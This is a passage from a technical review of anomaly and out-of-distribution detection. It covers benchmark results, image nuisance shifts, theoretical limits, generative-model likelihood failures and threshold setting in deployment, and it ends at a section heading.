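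ECOD and HBOS have an AUROC of 62% on dependency anomalies, above the 50% expected by chance, even though they examine one feature at a time and these anomalies have ordinary values in every feature. Correlations in the normal data can explain the difference. If ten features always rise and fall together, a normal row is extreme in all of them or in none, and most rows are extreme in none. An anomaly with independent features is nearly always somewhat extreme in a few. A score that adds one tail term per feature then has an AUROC of 1 − 1.1⁻¹⁰, or about 61%.

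Labels often helped less than a suitable assumption about the anomalies. On local, global and dependency anomalies, most of the methods that learn from labels did worse than the best unsupervised detector. On local anomalies, only XGBOD matched LOF, and only when more than half of the training anomalies were labelled. XGBOD passes the scores of several unsupervised detectors to a classifier, so it uses their assumptions as well as the labels. Clustered anomalies were the exception, because a few labelled examples show what the others look like.

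These experiments cannot show how common each kind of anomaly is in real data. They are also partly circular, because the method for generating local anomalies produces points that deviate from a nearby cluster, which is what LOF measures. The normal rows are artificial too, so they may lack the irregularities that cause false alarms in practice.

The recipes also contain arbitrary choices. Multiplying each feature's mean by 5 raises a mean from 2 to 10 but leaves a mean of 0 unchanged, so the distance between the anomalies and the normal data depends on where each feature's zero is.

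Results for clustered anomalies can also depend on how a benchmark produces them. Emmott and colleagues controlled how tightly anomalies clustered in benchmarks built from real classes. ABOD, a detector based on the angles between a point and pairs of other points, clearly performed best on highly clustered anomalies. They suggest that taking local density into account may have helped, but LOF also does this and failed on ADBench's clusters.

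### Repeated anomalies and useless features

Han and colleagues also corrupted the original tables. In one test, they split each table into training and test data, then duplicated the anomalies up to six times in both parts. With six copies, the AUROC of unsupervised detectors fell by a median of 16.4% in relative terms, so an AUROC of 80% would fall to about 67%. The median change was −0.05% for semi-supervised methods and +0.13% for fully supervised ones, but every training anomaly had a label in this test, which is rare in practice.

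Their explanation is that unsupervised detectors rely on anomalies being rare. A table with 5% anomalies has 24% after copying. But copying also packs anomalies together. With k = 5, kNN normally gives an anomaly a low score only if the training data contain at least five similar points. After copying, one similar anomaly is enough, because its six copies fill all five nearest-neighbour places. The test changes both the number of anomalies and how tightly they cluster, so it can't separate the two effects.

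The *Supplementary Material for ADBench* reports that average precision rose in the same test. The chance level for average precision also rose, from 5% to 24% in the example above, so someone who looked only at average precision could conclude that repeated anomalies make detection easier.

In another test, Han and colleagues added columns of random numbers, up to half as many as the table already had. Even the worst fully supervised method lost no more than 5%, while unsupervised and semi-supervised methods lost up to 10%. A supervised method can learn to ignore a useless column, but kNN includes every column in its distances. Suppose an anomaly has a squared distance of 4 from its neighbours and a normal row has 1. If the random columns add about 10 to each, the anomaly's squared distance drops from four times the normal row's to about 1.3 times, and chance variation can easily make the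 normal row look more anomalous.

Emmott and colleagues found larger losses when they added many irrelevant features. ABOD's average result, converted from their log-odds scale, fell from an AUROC of about 80% to about 61%. Isolation forest's performance fell less than that of the other methods, which widened its lead.

The last corruption, wrong labels, affects only methods that use labels. Flipping 5% of the labels lowered AUROC by a median of 1.5% for semi-supervised methods and 1.9% for fully supervised ones, and severe label errors lowered it much more.

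### The http dataset

ADBench's http dataset shows how far apart two reasonable detectors can be. It contains 567,498 web connections with three features each, and 2,211 of them are anomalies. The *Supplementary Material for ADBench* reports these results:

| Detector | What it measures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Number of random cuts | 99.96% |
| PCA | Distance from a fitted flat surface | 99.7% |
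| CBLOF | Distance from large clusters | 99.6% |
| ECOD | Extreme values, one feature at a time | 98.1% |
| COF | How far apart linked neighbours are | 88.8% |
| LOF | Density compared with that of neighbours | 27.5% |
| LODA | Rarity of randomly weighted sums of features | 12.5% |
| kNN | Distance to the k-th neighbour | 3.4% |

One explanation is that the anomalies are nearly identical attacks, so each one's nearest neighbours are other attacks. Han and colleagues cut large tables to 10,000 rows, which leaves about 39 attacks in the http dataset, 27 of them in the training data. If all 27 are nearly identical, kNN gives a new attack a very low anomaly score for any k up to 27, which includes the usual defaults.

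The scores in the table support this explanation. An AUROC of 3.4% means that, on average, an attack is closer to its k-th neighbour than about 97% of normal connections are to theirs. These neighbours are more likely to be other attacks than normal connections, because an attack amid dense normal data would not stand out to isolation forest, PCA and ECOD.

If this explanation is right, kNN's performance should recover when the training data contain no attacks. *On Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2023) reports that DTE-NP, a close relative of kNN, has an AUROC of almost 100% on http when trained only on normal data. The test is imperfect because the detector and the data split also differ from ADBench's.

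Zheng and colleagues proved that, for points on a line, kNN can miss a cluster of anomalies beyond the edge of the normal data if k is too small. Isolation forest also has difficulty with such clusters, because the gap it needs grows with the square of the number of anomalies. It probably avoids this problem on http by using subsamples. A typical subsample of 256 rows contains only one attack on average, so each tree rarely has more than a few attacks to isolate.

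The neighbour explanation is plausible for kNN and LOF, but it doesn't account for every result. COF reaches 88.8% even though it also uses neighbours, and LODA falls to 12.5% without using them. The explanation is also an inference, because none of these papers measured the distances between the attacks. A direct test would be to remove near-duplicates from the training data, or raise k above 27, and run kNN again.

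### Changes to photographs that are not defects

A factory detector can also fail because normal images change. In *ShiftSplit-AD*, Muhamath (2026) tested this with a detector similar to PatchCore that uses DINOv2 features and averages the five largest patch distances. Muhamath altered only the normal test images, so any drop in AUROC had to come from higher scores on those images.

On MVTec-AD's bottles, random noise with a standard deviation of 20 lowered the AUROC from 100% to 74.2%. A threshold that flagged 5% of clean normal bottles flagged every noisy normal one, so a factory using it on noisy images would have rejected its entire output. The AUROC stayed well above 50% because many defective bottles still scored higher than the noisy normal ones.

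Leaving the defective images clean is unrealistic, since a noisy camera would affect them too. When Muhamath added noise to both groups, the AUROC was 72.6%, almost the same as when only the normal images were noisy. Noise can make normal and defective bottles harder to tell apart even when it affects both.

This result does not hold for every product. The average AUROC across four other categories (cable, hazelnut, metal nut and wood) barely changed, from 98.9% to 98.8%. The size of the effect on bottles is also uncertain, because a separate series with eight random draws gave an average of only 64.5% at the same noise level.

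Muhamath tried to remove the effect of noise by splitting each image's differences from normal into a broad pattern and a part concentrated in a few patches. Scoring only the concentrated part raised the AUROC on noisy bottles to 98.7%, but lowered the average AUROC on clean images of the four other categories from 98.9% to 91.3%. Real defects can also produce broad patterns, so removing these patterns can remove evidence of a defect.

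Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *NFAD*, varied the strength of the change as well as its type. Their basic detector trains one network on normal images to predict the features of a pretrained network, DINOv3, and treats large errors as signs of a defect. They altered the test images of VisA at three levels of severity. The last column shows the result when they also filtered the features, and all figures are image AUROC in per cent:

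| Change | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 3, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 97.7 | 92.8 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| Contrast | 91.9 | 85.1 | 71.0 | 75.6 |
| Blur | 98.5 | 97.6 | 94.7 | 95.7 |
| Noise | 95.3 | 89.4 | 80.6 | 85.1 |

Without any change, the AUROC is 98.8%. The strongest change in contrast therefore costs almost 28 points, and the strongest blur only 4.

The filter relies on a simple idea. Cao and colleagues altered the lighting and background of normal training images and recorded how the features moved. They kept the 32 main directions of movement, out of 768 dimensions, as the columns of a matrix V. If r is the difference between predicted and actual features, the filter removes the part that lies along these directions:

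$$r' = r - VV^{\top}r .$$

For example, if brightness moves features along the first of two axes, the filter reduces a difference of (3, 4) to (0, 4).

The filter recovers less than 5 of the 28 points lost to contrast. One reason may be that defects move features in many of the same directions as lighting does. On AeBAD-S, the 32 directions the filter removes contain 42% of the squared difference for both defective and normal patches, compared with 4% for randomly chosen directions. The filter therefore removes evidence of defects along with the effects of lighting.

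Cao and colleagues also ran the unfiltered detector on AeBAD-S with eight pretrained networks, without separate tuning. Its AUROC ranged from 55.2% with AugReg, a network trained on labelled photographs, to 86.7% with DINOv3. With two versions of DINOv2, it scored 63.0% and 85.1%. The comparison may favour DINOv3, because they designed the detector around it, but the product and the defects were the same throughout.

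### The Invisible Gorilla effect

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that an unfamiliar object can be easier to detect when it resembles the parts of an image that the classifier has learnt to rely on. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which many people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit.

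In the most direct test, Anthony and colleagues trained a classifier on chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright in these images. They then added a square covering 1% of the image to X-rays in the test set and tried to detect it with the Mahalanobis score. Changing the square from very bright to very dark lowered the AUROC by 6.3 points on average.

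The researchers then darkened the hearts in the training images, trained new classifiers and repeated the test. This time the dark squares were easier to detect than the very bright ones, for which the AUROC was 4.3 points lower. Because the squares were the same in both tests, this reversal is strong evidence that the result depends on which features the classifier has learnt to use.

Anthony and colleagues tested detectors on real objects in skin photographs from the ISIC dataset. They trained classifiers to tell malignant lesions from benign ones using images without ink marks or colour charts, then used images with these objects as OOD inputs, sorted by the object's colour. Red ink resembles a lesion, while green, purple and black ink do not. They also tested ink marks on metal nuts and pills from MVTec-AD. In all, they labelled 11,355 images by colour and tested 40 detectors.

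The 17 detectors that use a classifier's internal features had an average AUROC 7.1 points lower on the skin images when the object's colour was unlike a lesion's. The average drop was 1.5 points for the 13 detectors that rely mainly on the classifier's final layers. Several feature-based detectors still performed better, exceeding 90% even for dissimilar colours, while none of the final-layer detectors exceeded 77% on the colour charts.

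The effect varies greatly between objects. kNN scored about 86% on red ink and 70% on ink of other colours, but 91.3% on similar colour charts and 90.6% on dissimilar ones. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. The differences on MVTec-AD were sometimes larger, but they come from only 16 images of nuts and 18 of pills.

Red and black objects might also appear in different kinds of photograph, so Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts while preserving their texture. Turning the lesion-coloured charts black lowered the AUROC of 16 of the 17 feature-based detectors. Giving the other charts the colour of a lesion raised the AUROC of 12 detectors and lowered it for five. Colour therefore affects detection even when the rest of the photograph stays the same, although not every detector responds as the theory predicts.

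The Mahalanobis score gives little weight to deviations in directions where the classifier's features already vary a lot. Anthony and colleagues found that differences in the objects' colour tended to lie along these directions. This probably explains the gap, because an object of a very different colour can move the features a long way without raising the anomaly score much. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour reduced the gap for several detectors. Training with random colour changes reduced it less reliably, and strong changes lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

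Purple ink lowered the skin classifier's accuracy by 20 points and black ink lowered it by 9, so the classifier can fail on images that the detector is poor at flagging as unusual.

### Which causes have the best evidence

The best-supported cause of varying results is the type of anomaly. Changing it reverses the detectors' ranking on the same 47 tables, largely as expected from their formulas. The main uncertainty is how closely real anomalies resemble the four artificial types.

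The evidence that representation affects results is almost as strong. When Cao and colleagues changed little except the pretrained network, the AUROC changed by more than 30 points. Comparisons of text embeddings also show large differences. But pretrained networks differ in design, training data and training method, so these experiments do not show which property of a representation matters.

Contaminating data by repeating anomalies hurts unsupervised detectors across many tables, although the repetition also makes the anomalies cluster. ICLAD's results with clean and contaminated training data also suggest that contamination hurts detection.

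Nuisance changes, such as noise or a different ink colour, clearly alter results in some experiments, but they rank below contamination as an explanation because their effect is uneven. The same noise that ruined detection on bottles made almost no difference on four other products.

The evidence on test protocol is the least complete, because most comparisons between protocols also change the training data or the anomalies. Lee and Kang's study of dataset identity is an exception, because it kept the test images fixed. Although the evidence is less complete, changing the protocol can still affect results more than changing the detector.

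## What theory says detectors can and cannot guarantee

Detectors fail on different datasets partly because no anomaly score can work for every kind of anomaly. Theory explains this limit and identifies assumptions under which a detector is certain to improve as its training set grows.

### Every score has anomalies that defeat it

For any anomaly score, suppose a new source produces only inputs like the 1% of normal inputs with the lowest scores. The AUROC is then 0.5%, because a random normal input scores below one of these new inputs only if it also belongs to the lowest 1%, and then only half the time.

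The eight normal numbers in the earlier example were 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 10, 12, 14 and 16. With k = 2, kNN gives 0.15 a score of 0.05, which is lower than the score of any normal point. If a broken sensor always reports 0.15, the AUROC on its readings is therefore 0%. A long run of identical readings would reveal the fault, but a detector that scores one reading at a time cannot use that evidence.

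A better score cannot remove this weakness. If we divide the normal data into 100 equal groups in any way and treat each group in turn as the anomalies, the average AUROC is exactly 50% for every score, because the groups together make up the normal data. So a score with an AUROC above 50% on some groups must fall below 50% on others.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove a related result for detectors that use the exact distribution of the normal data. In one of their examples, the normal data have two independent Gaussian features, so the density at a point depends only on its distance from the centre. Moving every point onto a diagonal line without changing that distance produces data that look completely different, but their densities have the same distribution as before. A detector that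 uses only the density therefore has an AUROC of 50%.

A guarantee becomes possible once someone specifies the anomalies. If normal data have density p and anomalies have density q, the best score is the likelihood ratio:

$$s(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} .$$

The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no score catches more anomalies at a given false-alarm rate than the ratio q/p, where q is the density of anomalies and p is the density of normal inputs. If q is flat, meaning anomalies are spread evenly over the input space, this score ranks inputs by 1/p, so flagging low-density inputs is optimal. LUNAR's artificial anomalies and OUTFORMER's artificial tables amount to other choices of q.

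This argument rules out a detector that performs best on every possible dataset. It can't be used to predict that CBLOF will fail on the wine table or ECOD on vowels, because those results depend on where the anomalies in each table lie.

### How extra attributes hide an anomaly

The anomalies in these constructions lie among the normal data, but *No Free Lunch* (2023) describes a trade-off that also affects anomalies with a clearly abnormal feature. The more attributes a representation includes, the harder it becomes to detect an anomaly in any one of them.

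Suppose a detector trained on photographs of birds is tested on a bird with a very long beak. Each attribute of a normal bird varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the unusual beak is 3 standard deviations too long. If the detector adds up the squared deviations of all attributes, its AUROC falls from about 97% with beak length alone to 67% with 100 attributes and 52% with 10,000, because random variation in the other attributes hides the long beak. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) reports that, in a simplified Gaussian setting, the gap between the true and false positive rates shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of attributes. It concludes that no single pretrained representation will suit every task.

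Adding columns of random numbers in ADBench had the same effect. The trade-off is less useful for comparing embeddings, because you can't tell from an embedding's length how many irrelevant attributes it contains or how strongly it reflects the relevant one. On AG News, for example, LUNAR and LOF did much better with OpenAI's embeddings than with BERT's, even though OpenAI's have four times as many dimensions.

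### When more normal data guarantee better detection

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, examine which assumptions make detection learnable. Let D be a pair of distributions, one for normal and one for OOD data. An algorithm A receives n normal examples, S, and returns a rule A(S) that accepts or rejects each input. If R_D(h) is the average loss of rule h, detection is learnable for a collection of such pairs when

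$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S))-\inf_h R_D(h)\Big]\le \varepsilon(n),\qquad \varepsilon(n)\to 0,$$

for every pair in the collection. The rule has to approach the best available one, and the same bound ε(n) has to hold for the hardest pair.

When normal and OOD data overlap, it can be impossible to learn the best detection rule from normal examples alone. Suppose normal data are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and OOD data from 1 to 3. If 10% of test inputs are OOD, the best rule accepts everything up to 2. If 90% are OOD, the best rule accepts only values below 1. Each rule is wrong on 5% of inputs in its own case, but the training data are identical in both cases and so can't determine which rule to use. An algorithm that always accepts everything up to 2 is wrong on 45% of inputs in the second case, however many normal examples it is trained on.

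AUROC does not depend on the share of OOD inputs, but *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for it. Two kinds of OOD data that overlap with the normal data in different places can require different rankings, and normal examples alone do not determine which ranking is correct.

Ruling out overlap is not enough either. A finite sample leaves gaps between its points, and nothing in the sample shows whether a gap belongs to the normal data or to the anomalies. Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable for rules of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many different inputs. They then identify several conditions that restore a guarantee:

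- The number of possible inputs is finite, normal and OOD data do not overlap, and the network is large enough. Memorisation shows why this works: a rule that accepts only inputs from the training set never accepts an anomaly, and eventually it has stored every normal input.
- There are only finitely many possible normal distributions, and for each of them a single rule is nearly the best both at accepting the normal data and at rejecting every kind of OOD data that may occur with it. The excess error then falls almost as fast as 1/√n.
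- Normal and OOD data together fill a known region with a density that is neither very high nor very low, and some rule of limited complexity separates them perfectly. This excludes anomalies that all sit at one point.
- A gap of at least some fixed size separates normal from OOD data, and the inputs lie in a bounded range. kNN then approaches the best possible result, because the training data eventually come close to every normal input, while every anomaly stays at a distance.

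Digital images meet the finite-input condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels. No training set could cover enough of them for memorisation to work. The gap condition has a similar problem when there are many features. With one feature between 0 and 1 and a gap of 0.1, examples in each of ten intervals are enough. With 100 features, the same approach could need examples in more than 10¹⁰⁰ cells, unless the normal data occupy only a small part of the space.

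Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, also consider a weaker guarantee, in which the number of examples needed may depend on the distribution. Their results show how much depends on the shape of the data:

| Assumption | Guarantee if the sample size may vary | One sample size for all distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and OOD data do not overlap | No | No |
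| A gap of fixed size separates them | Yes | Yes, if the normal data lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and the density of one group changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, with the same limit on size |
| No overlap, and the normal data fill a convex region (one without holes or dents) | No, with two or more features | No |
| The same, and the normal data have a density | Yes | No |

For several of these cases, they use a very cautious procedure that accepts an input only if no OOD distribution compatible with the training data could have produced it.

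For real data, the main difficulty is checking the assumptions. Measuring the gap between normal data and anomalies requires examples of anomalies, which users often do not have. Fang and colleagues consider it an open question whether near-OOD detection is feasible, because classes as similar as those in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 may overlap.

The theorems do not explain why, with CIFAR-100, the softmax and energy scores do worse on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones. A gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs guarantees that some detector can succeed, but a particular score may still fail to capture the difference, as Li and colleagues argue about classifier-based detection.

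### Why low density is not the same as unfamiliarity

Many detectors treat inputs with low probability density as unfamiliar, but density depends on how we describe the data. Suppose a factory makes square tiles with sides between 0 and 1 metre, and the side length x has density 2x. The density is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9, so a tile with 0.1-metre sides looks rare.

Now describe the same tiles by their area, u = x². To get the new density, divide the old one by the rate at which u changes with x:

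$$p_U(u)=\frac{p_X(x)}{|du/dx|}=\frac{2x}{2x}=1 .$$

The density is 1 everywhere, so neither tile looks rare. With v = x⁴, the density becomes 1/(2x²), which is 50 for the small tile and about 0.6 for the large one, so the order reverses. The tiles are the same in all three descriptions.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, under mild conditions, a reversible change of coordinates can make the density match almost any ranking of the inputs. With at least two features, such a change can even swap the densities of a normal input and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Converting all data to a standard Gaussian distribution would therefore not determine which inputs are anomalous.

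They illustrate the problem with an image of 15,625 pixels. About one pixel in 1,000 is white, and nearly all the others are shades of black. The white pixels stand out to a viewer, but the black shades cover 1,000 times as much of the colour space, so both groups have the same density. A perfect density model would flag only a particular dark grey that people would hardly notice.

Some quantities do not depend on the coordinates. Tiles with sides of up to 0.1 metres make up 1% of production whether the factory records length or area, so ECOD's tail shares stay the same, but kNN's distances change. The likelihood ratio also stays the same, because a change of coordinates divides p and q by the same factor. Le Lan and Dinh favour such ratios because the user has to state what the anomalies are likely to be. A user who flags low density makes the same kind of assumption without stating it,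 since anomalies spread evenly over side length are not spread evenly over area.

Zhang and colleagues object that anomalies which never occur in the normal data have a density of zero, which no change of coordinates can raise, so a perfect density model would detect all of them. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise gives every possible image a positive density. Such a small overlap between normal and anomalous data may cause few errors in practice, but it means that even a perfect density model is not guaranteed to detect every anomaly.

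Dependence on coordinates is one reason a new embedding can change how detectors rank. It cannot explain the whole effect, because embeddings also discard information, while Le Lan and Dinh's result concerns coordinate changes that preserve all of it.

### The densest point can be one that never occurs

Density can be a misleading guide to which inputs are typical even without a change of coordinates. If samples have d independent features, each from a standard Gaussian distribution, the density is highest at the centre, where every feature is 0. But the squared distance of a sample from the centre is a sum of d terms that average 1 each, so when d is large, nearly all samples lie at a distance of about √d.

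A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers. In a standard Gaussian with that many features, samples typically lie about 55 from the centre, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The centre is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times as dense as a typical sample, but samples practically never come near it because the region around it has so little volume.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposes to flag inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. For a single input, the score is

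$$s_{\text{typ}}(x)=\big|-\log p(x)-H\big| ,$$

where H is the average of −log p over the normal data. At the centre of the Gaussian, −log p is 1,536 below its average, or about 39 standard deviations, so this score flags it easily. Like density itself, it changes with the coordinates.

### House numbers with a higher likelihood than the training photographs

This matters for generative models, which learn a density from images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained one called Glow on ordinary datasets and then measured the likelihood of images from other sources. The table gives the average number of bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood:

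| Training data | Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.39 | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.90 | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST digits) |

The Glow model, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned a much higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the photographs. PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder had the same problem. But a model trained on house numbers does not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs.

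Glow computes an image's likelihood by transforming the image into a vector and multiplying the density of that vector by a factor for how much the transformation stretches or compresses space. Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected this factor, which was higher for house numbers. But a version of Glow in which the factor is the same for every image also gave house numbers a higher likelihood, so the factor cannot be the only cause.

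They attribute the result to the averages and variances of the pixels. House-number images have roughly the same average pixel value as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less. In the Gaussian example, unfamiliar data with the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.3 lie about 17 from that centre instead of 55, so they have a much higher density than the normal data.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that normalizing flows, the family of models that includes Glow, learn how neighbouring pixels are related rather than what the image shows. House numbers have smooth surfaces, so a model that predicts each pixel from those around it can give them a high likelihood without having learnt anything about digits.

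Researchers disagree about whether the high likelihoods are errors. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) note in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* that a model's typical samples may lie outside its densest region. On this view, images of house numbers could have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs and still almost never occur.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the high likelihoods to estimation error. In their example, the normal data consist of a million equally likely images, and 100 other images never occur. A model that wrongly assigns 0.01% of the total probability to those 100 images makes each of them slightly more likely than any normal image, so it would be a bad detector. It would still be an excellent generator, because only one in 10,000 of its images would be wrong and the average log-likelihood of normal images would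 barely change, from −13.8155 to −13.8156.

They also criticise the typicality explanation. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time. In a long series of flips, all heads is the most probable single sequence, but the typical set excludes it because it has too many heads. Replacing one of the typical sequences with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability. The definition of the typical set gives no reason to prefer the original set to the new one.

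Estimation error is the more plausible explanation for the house-number result, since nobody expects a house number among photographs of animals and vehicles. Kirichenko and colleagues' finding then helps explain which images the error favors. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that the two kinds of image never overlap can't be tested.

A more accurate density model is not always a better detector. Zhang and colleagues treated one trained Glow model as the true distribution and trained a second on 40,000 samples drawn from the first. The true density detected photographs of celebrities' faces with an AUROC of 96%, while the less accurate second model reached 98%.

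### Fixes for generative models

Several fixes replace the likelihood with the ratio of a background model's density to the main model's, so an image that is easy to predict under both no longer looks familiar. The background can be a model of slightly altered training images, a general image compressor or a model trained on a broad collection of photographs. Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that such ratios are a principled method, not just a repair. This is right if the background resembles the anomalies. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* that methods trained with altered images as artificial outliers fail on some OOD datasets.

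Other fixes use more than one model or more than one input. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) starts from the fact that many models can fit the same training data, so the likelihood from any single model is unreliable for unfamiliar inputs. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, Song, Song and Ermon (2019) found that more elaborate statistics based on the likelihoods of individual images also fail, so they used dependencies between the images in a batch instead. Batches can reveal a problem like the stuck sensor, but they are less useful when a system has to judge each image separately.

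*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It combines several statistics from this process to detect a shift and describe what kind it is. Using several statistics can reveal differences that don't show up in a single likelihood. But if a system reduces them to one score, the argument about the lowest-scoring 1% applies to that score too.

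Training can also directly lower the likelihood a model assigns to chosen OOD images. Zhang and colleagues did this with a version of PixelCNN and found that the likelihood of normal images could remain high. The model can therefore separate the two groups, but ordinary training does not produce this result. The improvement may not extend to other OOD images. In Lee and Kang's tests, the gains from fitting classifier-based detectors mostly did not extend to other OOD images either.

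### Whether real anomalies are worst cases

The impossibility results concern either anomalies constructed to defeat a score or guarantees that must hold for every distribution in a large collection. Real anomalies may be much easier to detect. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, and because the detectors may be working with "average-case" samples. PatchCore's AUROC of 99% on MVTec-AD is compatible with every theorem described here, because the scratches and stains in that dataset do not lie where its score is low.

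The reply is weaker for some other datasets. All 14 unsupervised detectors in ADBench scored below chance on the yeast dataset, although nobody designed its anomalies to defeat them. Realistic changes in the type of anomaly also reversed the detectors' ranking. Fraud and spam can come closer to the worst case too, because fraudsters and spammers have a reason to imitate normal transactions and messages.

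"Average-case" also needs a definition, because an average depends on how common each kind of anomaly is.

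## Evidence from deployed systems

Anomalies are usually much rarer in deployment than in benchmarks, and the normal data slowly change. A detector with a high AUROC can therefore raise alarms that are nearly all false.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose a system receives one million inputs, of which 100 are novel. Its detector catches 95% of the novel inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the normal ones. That gives 95 true alarms and 0.05 × 999,900 = 49,995 false ones, so only about 0.2% of the alarms are right. If π is the share of novel inputs, TPR the share of them caught and FPR the share of normal inputs flagged, then

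$$\text{share of alarms that are right}=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}} .$$

For half the alarms to be right, the detector can flag only 95 of the 999,900 normal inputs, a false-positive rate of 0.0095%, or about 1 in 10,500.

A detector can have a high AUROC despite this problem. If the scores of normal and novel inputs follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, a detector that catches 95% of novel inputs at a false-positive rate of 5% has an AUROC of 99%. Raising its threshold until half its alarms are correct would leave it catching only about 21 of the 100 novel inputs. Performance at false-positive rates below 0.0095% can also change the AUROC by at most 0.01 percentage points, because that range is such a small part of the ROC curve. Two detectors can therefore have practically the same AUROC even if one catches nearly all novel inputs in that range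 and the other catches none. Average precision depends on how rare anomalies are in the test set, but they are 500 times as common in the median ADBench dataset as in this example.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same calculation for a small computer network, assuming a million log records a day and two intrusions that affect ten records each. Even if the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only one normal record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. Catching 70% of intrusions instead of 100% lowers the share of correct alarms only from about 67% to 58%, so the false-positive rate matters far more than the detection rate. Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring alarms if most were false.

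Some experiments support this concern. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier study in which people learnt to judge simulated security alarms. In one group's training set, 52% of the alarms were real; in the other's, 12% were. When both groups judged a new set, the group trained with more real alarms recognised more of the attacks and mistook fewer false alarms for attacks.

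### Setting a threshold without examples of the novelty

An operator who has no examples of the novelty to come can still control false alarms by using normal data that the detector did not train on. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe how. The operator scores n such examples, called the calibration set, and compares each new input x with them:

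$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\,s_i\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

Here sᵢ is the score of the i-th calibration example. If four of 999 calibration examples score at least as high as x, the result is 5/1,000 = 0.5%. If the operator flags every input with a value of at most 1%, a normal input has at most a 1% chance of being flagged. This holds for any detector if the new normal input and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information.

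The guarantee says nothing about how many anomalies the detector catches. Random scores would satisfy it too.

Very low false-positive rates also require a lot of calibration data, because the lowest rate that n normal examples can guarantee is 1/(n + 1). A rate of 0.0095% takes at least 10,526 normal examples. With that minimum, the threshold is the highest score among them, so one unusual example can change it a lot. The guarantee holds only on average across possible calibration sets, and for about 14% of them the actual false-positive rate would be more than twice the target.

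An operator may prefer to limit the share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure takes the p-values for a batch of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Here α is the target for the expected share of alarms that are false. Hennhöfer and colleagues applied the procedure to an isolation forest on tabular space-shuttle data, with 1,000 calibration examples and a target of 20%. In this run, 18% of the alarms were false and the detector caught 99% of the anomalies.

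This result depends on anomalies being fairly common. With 1,000 calibration examples and a 20% target, the procedure flags either at least 0.5% of the inputs or none. If only one input in 10,000 were novel, it would nearly always flag nothing.

Unnoticed anomalies in the calibration set can make a detector miss new ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 calibration examples are anomalies and have the ten highest scores. A new anomaly that scores below them gets a p-value of at least 11/1,001, or about 1.1%, so a 1% threshold misses it. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) found that such contamination often lowers the false-alarm rate well below its target and makes the detector miss more anomalies. If the hidden anomalies score lower than normal data, contamination can instead raise the false-alarm rate above the target.

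Other operators set their threshold according to the number of alarms they can handle. At the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, electronic filters called triggers select within microseconds which collisions to record. *Machine Learning for Anomaly Detection in Particle Physics* (2023) explains that physicists choose an anomaly trigger's false-positive rate to fit its permitted recording rate. This keeps the workload predictable, but the threshold then depends on storage space rather than on how unusual a collision must be to deserve attention.

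### When normal data drift

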